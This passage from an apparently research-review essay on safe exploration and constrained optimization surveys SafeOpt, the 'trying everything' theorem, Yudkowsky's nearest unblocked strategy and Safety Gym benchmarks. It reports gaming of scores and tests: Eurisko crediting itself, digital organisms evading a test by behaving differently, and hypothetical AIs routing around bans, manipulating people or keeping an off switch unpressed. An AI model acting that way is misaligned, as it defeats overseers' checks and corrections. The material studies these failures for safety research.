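In this example, the trial was at the edge of the region SafeOpt had certified as safe, well above the true threshold of 4. The known safe set usually ends inside the true limit, and the gap depends on how much the learner knows.

Suppose that on a continuous scale f falls at a steady rate s toward the true limit, the point where it crosses h, and that the last certified choice is a distance D from that limit. That choice scores h + sD, so once SafeOpt has measured it exactly, the Lipschitz rule certifies a further distance of sD/L. If s is half of L, each round covers half the remaining distance. The edge of the certified region approaches the true limit without passing it. If measurements are accurate only to within ε, the expansion stops when the score at the edge is within ε of h. The learner can thus sample far from the true limit early in training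 and close to it later while following the same rule.

Whether a learner samples near the edge of its known safe region depends on its incentive to expand that region. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, a simpler algorithm that picks the choice with the highest upper bound within the same kind of known safe set and makes no special effort to enlarge it. On 100 randomly generated functions, SafeOpt came closer on average to the best score that could be reached safely. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because it didn't try low-scoring choices just above the safety threshold, which would have opened the way to better ones. This supports the claim that learners sample near the edge when they gain from a larger safe set, but the comparison measured performance and didn't count trials near the edge. On data from rats with spinal injuries, the choices the two algorithms tried had very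 similar average scores.

SafeOpt guarantees, with a probability the user sets in advance, that it will never try an unsafe choice and will eventually find a choice scoring within ε of the best it can safely reach. It can't cross unsafe choices to reach another safe region. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to robots by also trying control policies that haven't been certified as safe. If the robot reaches the border of the states from which a learned backup controller is known to work, the backup takes over. By design, an experiment may run right up to this border.

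The guarantee also requires valid confidence intervals. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they know of replaces the theoretical interval with a rule of thumb, such as two standard deviations on each side, because the theoretical one is often too wide to allow any exploration. They ran SafeOpt with this rule 10,000 times on a randomly generated function, and 2,862 of the runs tried at least one unsafe choice. This figure comes from one function and one threshold, so it isn't a general failure rate, but it shows what can go wrong when a learner slightly overestimates the safe region and regularly samples at its edge.

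*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) and *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still use the basic design of expanders and maximizers.

### Parts of the boundary that don't matter

SafeOpt's trial of setting 3 gave information that might never be useful. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, argue that this is a general weakness of methods that treat enlarging the safe set as a goal in itself. Their example uses StageOpt, a relative of SafeOpt that first expands the safe set and then optimizes within it. In the example, StageOpt runs many of its trials close to the safety limit even though the best choice is already known to be safe, so those trials cannot lead to a better one.

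Their alternative, GoOSE, is an add-on to an ordinary optimizer that ignores safety. The optimizer suggests a choice, and GoOSE allows it if it is in the known safe set. Otherwise, GoOSE tries known-safe choices that could help certify the suggestion as safe, or certify an intermediate choice on the way to it. It continues until it certifies the suggestion or finds that it can't do so to the required accuracy, in which case the optimizer has to suggest something else. In the device example, GoOSE would not try setting 3 unless the optimizer suggested that setting or a lower one.

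On simulated functions, GoOSE found good choices faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt. The advantage was larger in two dimensions than in one, because a two-dimensional safe region has many more boundary points that don't affect the answer. Turchetta and colleagues also simulated a rover crossing real Martian terrain, which had to avoid slopes steeper than 25 degrees. GoOSE needed only 30% as many samples to find a first safe path to its target as an earlier method that explores without a target. (These experiments used fixed intervals of three standard deviations, so the formal guarantee doesn't strictly cover them.)

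If GoOSE gives every uncertified choice the same priority, it becomes equivalent to that earlier method and explores the whole boundary. Information-seeking therefore does not always lead to the edge. It does when the learner needs to know about something beyond the edge, or when its designer has told it to map the whole region.

*On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) reaches a related conclusion for a controller with a constraint on its actions. In each state the controller proposes an action, and the system uses the nearest action that the learned constraint permits. A perfect constraint would permit exactly the viable actions, those after which the system can still avoid failure forever. The paper proves that a much less accurate constraint can produce the same behavior. It only has to permit the viable action nearest to the proposal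 and exclude the critical set, which is all the non-viable actions at least as near to the proposal.

For example, suppose the actions in some state run from 0 to 2, those up to 0.5 are viable, and the controller proposes 0.7. The nearest viable action is 0.5, at a distance of 0.2, so the critical set is everything above 0.5 up to and including 0.9. Wrongly permitting an action of 1.5 would make no difference, because the system would always use 0.5 instead, which is nearer to the proposal. The system therefore only needs to learn about failures between 0.5 and 0.9.

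This was tested on a simulated hovering craft with one state variable and a simple linear controller. After 20 short episodes and 196 samples, the learned policy's actions differed from the ideal ones by an average of 2% of the action range, but the learned constraint left out 43% of the viable set. When the controller proposed actions at random, any non-viable action could matter, and the constraint grew until it left out only 9%.

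The linear controller's samples gathered near the ideal policy. When the controller proposes an action that isn't viable, the ideal action is the nearest viable one, which always lies on the boundary of the viable set. So this learner also sampled near a limit, but it had no incentive to gain information. It followed the controller wherever the current constraint allowed, and the controller pushed it toward the boundary. The result therefore fits the boundary claim better than the sampling claim. The method also learned partly from the four times the craft entered a failure state, which SafeOpt is designed to prevent.

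### A theorem about trying everything

SafeOpt can stay safe because it assumes that similar choices have similar scores and seeks only the best choice it can reach safely. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens to an agent that makes no such assumption but must still eventually behave optimally.

The agent acts forever and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The value of a policy, V^π, is the discounted average of its expected future rewards, and V* is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same position. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V* − V^π tends to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Because V* is measured from the agent's current position, an agent that has fallen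 into an inescapable trap still counts as optimal if it does as well as any policy could from inside the trap.

The theorem also needs an assumption called No Heaven, which is that the agent's value in the real environment does not approach 1, so the agent never reaches a point from which it gets near-maximal reward for the rest of time. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of limited length would cause the event with at least some probability ε. If the event is the agent's destruction, then the agent is eventually destroyed or reaches a point where it no longer has any recurring opportunity to destroy itself. The second outcome is called incapacitation, because an agent able to act freely in the real world would normally have such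 opportunities.

The proof starts by showing that the agent tries everything. Suppose it has pulled a lever seven times, always with bad results, and never pulls it again. Now imagine a world identical to the real one except that the eighth pull brings maximal reward forever. This world is computable and consistent with everything the agent has seen. Pulling the lever there has a value of 1, while the No Heaven assumption keeps the value of leaving it alone some way below 1. An agent that never pulls the lever again would therefore not be asymptotically optimal in the imagined world, as the definition requires. So the agent must pull the lever an eighth time, and by the same argument a ninth, and so on forever. Induction extends this result from single actions to plans of any length.

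Suppose the agent carries out the dangerous plan infinitely often, and each attempt causes the event with probability at least ε. Then the chance of avoiding the event through N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which tends to zero as N grows.

As a child, one of the paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to, because it could otherwise miss out on something wonderful forever.

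Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that approach optimal behavior only on average over time. Three well-known agents with one of these guarantees (the Thompson sampling agent, BayesExp and Inq) try everything even when the No Heaven assumption fails. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming an agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

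### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is about exploration in general and gives little support to the sampling claim. It contains no measure of distance, so it can't imply that trials will gather near a limit. If anything, an agent that tries every plan infinitely often spreads its trials over the whole space, including places far from any limit. The theorem also doesn't specify when the fatal attempt will happen. It could come in the first hour or after a trillion years, so a real training run may end before it occurs.

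Its main assumption, that the agent must treat every computable world as possible, is also very strong. These include worlds where the eighth pull of a lever does something unlike the first seven. SafeOpt's Lipschitz condition rules out such worlds. Sui and colleagues consider their problem hopeless without some assumption of this kind, so the two results are compatible. A learner can explore safely if it knows enough about how its environment generalizes, but not if it has to allow for every possibility.

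An agent can also stop exploring. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward according to its beliefs about all computable worlds, is not asymptotically optimal and may eventually decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues give a small example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. One action always pays 0.5. The other pays nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never pays. At the start, there is a 25% chance that the uncertain action already pays, so testing it once has a value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. If the agent tests it at step 100 and gets nothing, it is then about 99% sure that the action will never pay, and another test has a value of at most about 0.46. The agent therefore gives up on the action for good, perhaps wrongly.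 Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what continued exploration leads to.

They think the theorem matters in practice because it holds for such general environments. If it held only for simple ones, better AI might solve the problem, as it might prevent self-driving car crashes. This is a fair reason not to adopt asymptotic optimality as a design goal. It isn't evidence that current systems behave this way, because the theorem doesn't cover learners that can stop exploring or that rule out strange environments in advance.

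### Leaving exploration to a mentor

The same paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which aims for a more modest target than asymptotic optimality. Mentee exploits according to its own beliefs but leaves all exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot if the task is flying. When it hands over control, it learns from what the mentor does and what happens next.

The difficult part is deciding when to hand control to the mentor. Mentee has probability distributions over possible environments and mentor policies, and it calculates how much it expects these to change if the mentor takes control for one or more steps. The larger the expected change, the more likely it is to defer. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero and that Mentee's performance ends up at least as good as the mentor's. Deferring becomes rare because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty,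 and if it kept deferring with some fixed probability, it would have to gain an infinite amount of information. The proof requires that the mentor's true policy be among those Mentee considers possible, and that rewards beyond some fixed horizon count for very little.

Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step after an agent entered it. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random, so it was safe but not very good. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor, and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

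Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and the proof doesn't cover the rest of its behavior, so it could still generalize badly from what it has seen and enter a trap while exploiting. Mentee seeks information as actively as Inq does, but if the mentor stays well away from a limit, Mentee's exploration will too, and Mentee may never learn exactly where the limit is.

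## The nearest unblocked strategy argument and its replies

The rerouting claim has no theorem comparable to those for budgets or safe exploration. The main argument for it is informal and comes from Yudkowsky, whose edge instantiation hypothesis already included the idea that banning one extreme solution leads to another. He develops this idea in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. Suppose an AI system ranks some plan highest, and its designers add a penalty that they think excludes everything bad about it. The system may then rank highest whichever plan is most like the old one without triggering the penalty.

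His example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The programmers then give it more computing power, so it can consider a wider range of plans, and it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty of 100 units for any event in which the AI administers heroin. After the next improvement, it plans to use cocaine. When they penalize every prohibited drug, it plans to research a new one. When they penalize the AI for forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin, then to pay people to do it. Once the penalties cover all involuntary drugging, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

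A penalty on persuasion stops this, and the AI goes back to the garbage. Its abilities keep growing until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. It then finds an option that no penalty covers, which is to alter human brains so that they produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

The story assumes favorable conditions for the programmers. They spot every plan before the AI carries it out, and the AI doesn't deceive them or resist their edits until the end. Even so, they can't tell whether a patch has solved the problem or will last only until the AI can consider more plans.

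### Taking the best of what is left

The argument is easier to examine as a small optimization problem. Let A be the set of available plans and U(x) the score of plan x. The system picks the plan in A with the highest U(x). If the designers ban a set of plans B, the system picks the highest-scoring plan in A that is not in B, regardless of why they banned B.

Suppose four unwanted plans score 10, 9.8, 9.7 and 9.5, and the intended plan scores 6. If designers ban each unwanted plan the system picks, the first three bans each move it to the next unwanted plan, and the score drops by at most 0.2 each time. The fourth ban moves it to the intended plan, and the score drops by 3.5. A very small drop in score after a ban is therefore a sign that the system has found another unwanted plan.

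Penalties must be large enough to act as bans. If the designers subtract 3 points from each unwanted plan as it turns up, the four plans end up with scores of 7, 6.8, 6.7 and 6.5. The system then goes back to the first plan, because it has the highest score even after the penalty. In this example, each penalty has to be more than 4 points.

The result depends on the banned plan having several near-equivalents. With only one unwanted plan, one ban would be enough. The result also depends on the intended plan scoring low. If it scored 9.9, the system would choose it over the other three unwanted plans as soon as the designers banned the top plan.

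The search must also be able to find the substitutes. Suppose that after the first ban it has an independent 10% chance of finding each of the other three unwanted plans. It then has about a 73% chance (0.9³) of missing all three and settling on the intended plan. If the chance of finding each one rises to 90%, the chance of missing all three falls to 0.1%. A patch that works on a weak system can therefore fail on a stronger one.

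This arithmetic does not imply that the substitute will resemble the banned plan. That conclusion also requires assuming that plans with similar scores tend to get them in similar ways. Heroin and cocaine fit this assumption well, since both affect mood through brain chemistry. If the second-best plan got its score in an unrelated way, the search would still get around the ban, but it would be wrong to call the substitute "nearest" to the banned plan.

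### When a ban works

Yudkowsky limits the argument in much the same way. He expects the problem in domains too complicated for designers to describe every plan close to the banned one. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that designers who ban a program from playing in the center can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is strategically almost the same.

Chess is too complicated for people to identify every good move, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its designers don't need an endless series of patches to tell it which positions are good. A program without a sound way of judging positions could still replace a banned move with a similar bad one. Yudkowsky imagines an early chess program that, for some strange reason, kept throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If its programmers banned that move, it might well throw the queen onto the left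 edge for the same reason.

A ban can be hard to write even when its target is easy to describe. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated shape, so a list of banned molecules would leave gaps. Yudkowsky therefore recommends that AI systems choose from a whitelist of permitted strategies rather than from everything not yet banned. Omissions from a whitelist deprive the system of useful plans, while omissions from a list of bans may let harmful plans through.

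### Eurisko and the naval wargame

One of the earliest cases is Eurisko, a program that searched for good designs and for new rules of thumb to guide its search. Lenat, who described it in *EURISKO*, entered it in a 1981 tournament of the wargame Traveller, which had more than a hundred pages of rules and gave each player a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of futuristic ships. Most entrants brought about 20 large, fairly agile ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko won the tournament with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the opponent lost every ship and Eurisko still had more than 40.

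Some of Eurisko's methods depended on oddities in the rules. Its fleet included a tiny ship so agile that no reasonable enemy could hit it. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the front alone while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes another method. The rules required each fleet to keep some ships back as fuel tenders, and Eurisko used warships for this so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with undamaged ones at the rear.

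The organizers then banned the repair of damaged ships and made trading places slower. For the 1982 tournament, Eurisko produced a fleet of mostly very fast ships with no armor, and its opponent in the final resigned without firing a shot. According to Lenat, the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole was to have a damaged ship fire on itself and sink, so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

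Eurisko found new exploits after the patches, but whether they were near the old ones depends on which features are compared. The slow, armored fleet of 1981 and the fast, unarmored fleet of 1982 were nearly opposites. However, the self-sinking ship partly replaced trading places, since both kept damaged ships from weakening the front line. Someone who chose a test of resemblance after seeing the two fleets could easily get either answer.

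Lenat also shaped Eurisko's results. He reviewed its work about every 12 hours of running time, deleted rules he considered bad and rewarded those he liked. He credited the first win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko, but added that neither could have won alone.

Eurisko also gamed its own scoring system. It gave each rule of thumb a worth of up to 1,000, and one newly created rule soon reached 999. Lenat found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Tricks like this were particularly hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small part of the code where no rule could change it. Many different tricks would have needed to change that part, so he could block them without identifying each one.

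The tournament organizers apparently did something similar. According to an account on LessWrong, they told Lenat after his second win that they would cancel the competition if he entered again, and he agreed to stay out.

### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

A second case, from digital evolution, involves no strategist. Small programs copy themselves with random changes, and those that copy fastest spread. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from the field, including one from Charles Ofria. He was studying how such programs cope with high mutation rates and wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

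Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. He changed the test to use the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but rates kept rising because organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its descendants could then replicate faster in the normal environment.

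Repeating the test might not have solved the problem. An organism that performs the tasks half the time passes five independent tests with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, but one that performs them a tenth of the time passes with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. More testing could therefore have favored organisms that used the same method but performed the tasks less often. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. This measured replication in the population itself, so behaving differently in a test no longer helped.

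This is a better example of a *nearest* unblocked strategy than Eurisko's second fleet. Both of the organisms' methods relied on behaving differently in the test than afterward, and the second appeared when a patch blocked the first.

The same collection includes some patches that worked and others that failed. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height of their center of gravity. Some were tall towers that didn't move. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, and evolution produced long poles that toppled head-first and swung their feet into the air. William Punch and a group of physicists ran a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it placed all the atoms at a single point. After the physicists patched their model to prevent this, the search found arrangements that broke a different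 physical law.

By contrast, when robots in the video game NERO evolved a wiggle that let them walk up walls, the developers fixed the bug and the robots then went around the walls. A group studying learning found that its networks ignored which objects were food and which were poison, because the two always alternated. Randomizing the order solved the problem.

These stories show that the effect occurs in ordinary searches without any intent to evade a rule, but they can't show how often. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising anecdotes and published 32 of the 90 submissions. Patches that worked were less likely to become stories, and nobody counted them. The cases suggest that patches last longer when they remove a flaw that several exploits share, but this pattern comes from a handful of examples, interpreted by people who already knew which patches had lasted. A better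 test would close loopholes one at a time during training and record what follows, as Liu and colleagues do with their simulated regulations.

### Learning the reason for a patch

If bans fail because they are too narrow, a system might do better to work out what they have in common. Stuart Armstrong gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and it breaks vases of other colors. Armstrong suggests that the robot treat these bans as examples and infer a general rule against breaking vases. He hopes that, with enough varied examples, a system could infer restrictions very different from any it had received, such as a rule against imprisoning small children.

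In the numerical example, a system that had seen the first two bans might infer what all four unwanted plans have in common and go straight to the intended plan. Modern machine learning generalizes well from examples, so this is a serious reply. It works best when the intended rule is simpler than the alternatives, as "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors, but it may fail when an unintended rule is simpler. For example, if people deliver rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may fit the data better than any account of why they press it. Armstrong himself warns that the system might learn to manipulate people.

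Yudkowsky doubts that people could produce a set of labeled examples that covers all the ways a plan can go wrong. As with any other limit, the more plans a system searches, the more likely it is to find one that the learned rule wrongly allows. If that plan scores higher than the intended one, the system will choose it. Learning the reason for a patch can greatly reduce the number of patches needed, but it doesn't rule out this failure.

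### Making the intended plan score best

Designers can also correct the score. If they raise the intended plan's score from 6 to 10.1, they don't need any bans. Raising it only to 9.6 still reduces the number of bans needed from four to three.

This is the most complete reply when designers can do it, as in chess, where the score can be the result of the game. Elsewhere they usually have to rely on a proxy. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the examples of test scores for education and step counts for health. Krcah's second measure shows how a new proxy can remove one loophole and open another. The corrected score has to rank the intended plan above every other plan the search can find, including those the designers haven't thought of.

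In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano broadly accepts the argument but sees it as a reason to reject designs that maximize an explicit goal with improvised penalties for bad solutions. He thinks advanced AI is unlikely to be built this way, since such a design looks hopeless for many reasons, and that researchers exploring better designs may never face the problem. Yudkowsky replies that their real disagreement may be over whether advanced systems will maximize anything over a large set of options. He expects that they will, even if their designers start from another approach.

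### Searching less hard

Another group of replies keeps the score unchanged and weakens the search. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough. This helps only partly in the numerical example, because any threshold low enough to admit the intended plan also admits the four unwanted plans, which score higher. If the system picked at random among the five, it would choose the intended plan one time in five. Accepting only scores between 5 and 7 would solve this case, but the designers would have to know roughly what the intended plan scores, and other bad plans might score in the same range.

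Satisficing also leaves extreme plans acceptable, as in Yudkowsky's cauldron example. LessWrong's *Mild optimization* gives his further objection that an AI looking for a good enough plan may accept building a second AI that maximizes the score, or rewriting itself to maximize it. A satisficer therefore has no built-in tendency to remain one. This matters most for systems that can redesign themselves. Stopping at the first acceptable plan can still meaningfully restrict a simple program, especially if it tries familiar plans first.

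Jessica Taylor's quantilizer avoids some of these problems by limiting how strongly the system selects. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, illustrates the danger of selecting too strongly with a system that must make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, such as the actions people take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how common they are under D. If D consists of human actions, a quantilizer with q = 1 imitates people, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action that people ever take.

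For any action a, the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by a cost c(a) that is never negative and adding over all actions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c] / q.

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of an action drawn from the base distribution. This holds for every such cost function, including costs the designers never measured.

Suppose people choose each of the four unwanted plans once in 10,000 decisions and the intended plan in 5% of decisions, and that everything else scores below 6. A maximizer always picks the unwanted plan that scores 10. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks an unwanted plan 4% of the time and the intended plan 96% of the time. If each unwanted plan does 1,000 units of damage and all other plans do none, the expected damage is 0.4 for people, 40 for the quantilizer and 1,000 for the maximizer. Bans are also more useful with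 the quantilizer. Banning one unwanted plan lowers its chance of picking any of them from 4% to about 3%, whereas the maximizer picks the next one.

The bound's usefulness depends on the base distribution, and 40 units of damage may still be far too much. The bound also applies to only one choice at a time. If a system makes two separate choices with q = 1/8, and harm comes only from a particular combination of actions, the expected harm can be 64 times the base level instead of 8. Ranking whole sequences of actions avoids this but is much harder.

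Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when quantilization helps. In theory, it offers the best guarantee when the score can greatly overstate how well an action does but can understate it only to a limited extent. If the score can be far off in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three tasks with flawed scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. In another, a car had to get over a hill but was scored on its distance to the right. The third was a pinball game where a player could score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained only to maximize the score got high scores but did badly at the real task in all three cases. The quantilizers did better at the real task.

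The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Much of their advantage over the maximizers may therefore have come from staying close to what people did. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

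### Not running the search

Yudkowsky's preferred answer is to avoid building a system that works against its limits. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* proposes that an advanced AI should be designed never to come into conflict with its operators. If the operators don't want an AI to use the internet, they should first aim to build one that wouldn't try to use it even with a connection. Disconnecting the computer is still sensible, but only as a backup, like the containment building at a nuclear power plant, where nobody plans for the core to melt down.

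A search for ways around a barrier may consider methods the barrier's designers never imagined. Even if it finds nothing, the designers have used computing power on a search they hoped would fail. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* gives two ways to avoid this. Designers can align the system well enough in some domain that any plan it finds there is acceptable, or they can keep it from searching that domain at all. In the numerical example, the first approach makes the intended plan score best, and the second keeps the system from evaluating the four unwanted plans.

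The second approach is hard because useful searches tend to include unwanted ones. A capable system looking for ways to fetch coffee may also consider how to avoid being shut down, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. If its designers add a term to its goal that rewards having an off switch, the best plan may be to keep the switch but make sure nobody presses it. If they add a term for letting people press it whenever they want to, the best plan may be to influence what people want. If they reward shutting down after someone presses the switch, the system may first build a helper to fetch the coffee. Applying the principle one clause at a time can thus run into the nearest unblocked strategy problem again, and Yudkowsky calls implementing the principle a major open problem.

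## Simulated control tasks: how close trained agents come to a cost limit

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* contains a small test task in which the shortest route runs along a cliff. In the standard software version, Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, the learner has to get from the bottom-left corner of a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns to the bottom-right corner. The ten squares between these corners are the cliff. Each step earns −1, but a step into the cliff earns −100 and sends the learner back to the start.

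The shortest safe path, which goes up one row, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal, takes 13 steps. A path along the top row takes 17. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, learn different paths even when both explore by taking a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning learns the path along the edge and sometimes falls off while exploring. Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid.

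Both algorithms keep a table Q(s, a) of the total future reward they expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, which earns a reward r and leads to a new state s′, they move Q(s, a) toward a target:

- Q-learning: r + the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′
- Sarsa: r + Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the learner actually takes next

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Q-learning estimates the value of always taking the best action, while Sarsa estimates the value of the policy it is following, including its random actions.

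On a square above the cliff, 8 steps from the goal, the best action is worth −8 and stepping off the cliff is worth −113 (100 for the fall and 13 to cross again). Q-learning values the square at −8. Sarsa steps off the cliff 2.5% of the time, so on average it values the square at about 0.975 × (−8) + 0.025 × (−113), or −10.6. The difference of 2.6 adds up to about 26 over the ten squares beside the cliff, far more than the 4 extra steps it takes to go along the top row.

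Q-learning learns the better path, along the edge, but with exploration at 10% it falls on roughly a quarter of its attempts to cross and receives a reward of about −50 per episode during training. A learner that follows the top row receives about −22.

Sarsa stays away from the cliff because its own random moves could take it over the edge. If exploration fades out slowly enough, Sarsa learns the same values as Q-learning and moves to the edge as well. By a rough calculation, once less than about 0.75% of actions are random, even a two-step detour loses more reward than it saves by preventing falls. In Gymnasium's optional slippery version, the learner sometimes moves sideways by accident, so it has a reason to stay away from the edge even after it stops exploring.

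The grid supports the boundary claim in a simple case, because better optimization with less noise moves the path closer to the cliff. However, the grid's designer put the shortest path along the cliff. If the goal were in the top-right corner, the learner would gain nothing by walking beside it.

### Training under a cost budget

The penalty for falling is fixed in advance in the cliff task. Under a cost budget, the designer chooses how much cost to allow, and the training algorithm has to find a penalty that produces it. Lagrangian methods do this by training the policy to maximize J_r − λJ_c and adjusting the multiplier λ as they go:

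λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

Here η is a small step size. The multiplier rises while cost is over the budget d and falls while it is under.

In the earlier delivery robot example, with a budget of 25 and η = 0.01, the robot always drives fast at λ = 0. This has a cost of 40, so λ rises to 0.15. Driving fast still scores higher, so λ rises again, to 0.30. Driving slowly now scores higher, so the cost drops to 10 and λ falls back to 0.15. The robot then alternates between costs of 40 and 10. Its average cost approaches the budget, although it never uses a policy with that cost.

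A neural network changes more gradually, so its cost tends to oscillate. The multiplier λ keeps growing while cost is above the limit of 25. It is still high when cost returns to the limit, which can push cost well below 25 before λ falls. PID Lagrangian methods reduce these swings by also reacting to the size of the current excess and how fast it is changing. Fan and colleagues note that this takes extra tuning.

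At each update, constrained policy optimization (CPO) estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then makes the change that it estimates would raise reward the most while staying within the cost limit and keeping the new policy close to the old one. It has no multiplier that builds up over time. A simpler method, CRPO, takes a step to raise reward when the policy is within the limit and a step to lower cost when it is not.

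None of these methods rewards an agent for reaching the cost limit. If a policy has a cost of 15 and the limit is 25, λ can fall no lower than zero, and at zero the agent only maximizes reward. Its cost will then rise only if training finds policies with both higher reward and higher cost.

### Safety Gym and its successor

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed budgets of this kind as the standard way to study safe exploration and released Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots drive to a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. The usual budget is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. If each step in contact with a hazard adds 1 to the cost, the robot can touch hazards for 2.5% of the episode and stay within the budget.

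OpenAI's announcement of the *Safety Gym* benchmark reported that Lagrangian methods did "surprisingly better than CPO", which overturned an earlier result. CPO's updates are designed to stay within the cost limit, but they rely on estimates, and errors in them can lead to violations.

Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, gives second-hand figures for SafetyPointPush2, a box-pushing task from Safety Gym's successor, Safety-Gymnasium. Its page *Safe Reinforcement Learning on SafetyPointPush2 v0* lists mean final costs of 59.9 for PPO and 106.9 for TRPO, two standard training algorithms, with no budget. Their Lagrangian versions had mean costs of 31.3 and 28.2. The page does not state the budget, but if it was the usual 25, the Lagrangian versions exceeded it by about 25% and 13%.

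That would put both Lagrangian agents above the limit but much closer to it than the unrestricted ones, as expected under the boundary claim. A third method, PPO-FAB, had a mean cost of only 7.7. The standard deviations for the two Lagrangian methods are about twice their means. If these describe variation between episodes, a minority of very high-cost episodes accounts for much of the average, and few episodes may have had costs near 25.

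The agents also performed poorly at the task. PPO's mean reward was 0.41 without a budget and 0.60 with one, a difference much smaller than the variation within either condition. The boundary theorem applies to the best permitted policy, which these agents probably did not come close to, so their final costs are a weak test of the boundary claim.

### An algorithm built to reach the limit

Fan and colleagues provide more direct evidence, which goes against the boundary claim for ordinary learners. They trained agents on SafetyPointGoal1, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simple robot drives to a goal, and compared their own algorithm, Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient (BSPG), with CRPO and with ESPO, which chooses its updates by how far the reward and cost gradients agree. As well as reward and cost, they measured how far each agent's cost was from the limit, which they believe earlier work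 had not explicitly reported.

BSPG earned the highest reward and kept its cost near the limit. The costs of CRPO and ESPO both settled well below it. Fan and colleagues present these results as curves and give no figures for the limit, the final rewards or the final costs, so it is uncertain how far each method's cost was from the limit.

BSPG's update has two parts. The first takes the reward gradient and removes the part that would change the cost:

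g_r − (⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖²) g_c

The second part moves the policy along the cost gradient in proportion to the remaining slack, so it raises cost when the policy is below the limit and lowers it when above. Suppose that increasing the policy's first parameter raises both reward and cost, while increasing its second raises only reward, with g_r = (3, 1) and g_c = (1, 0). The first part of the update is then (0, 1), which discards the 3 units of reward gradient that would have raised the cost. Any movement toward the limit therefore comes from the second part.

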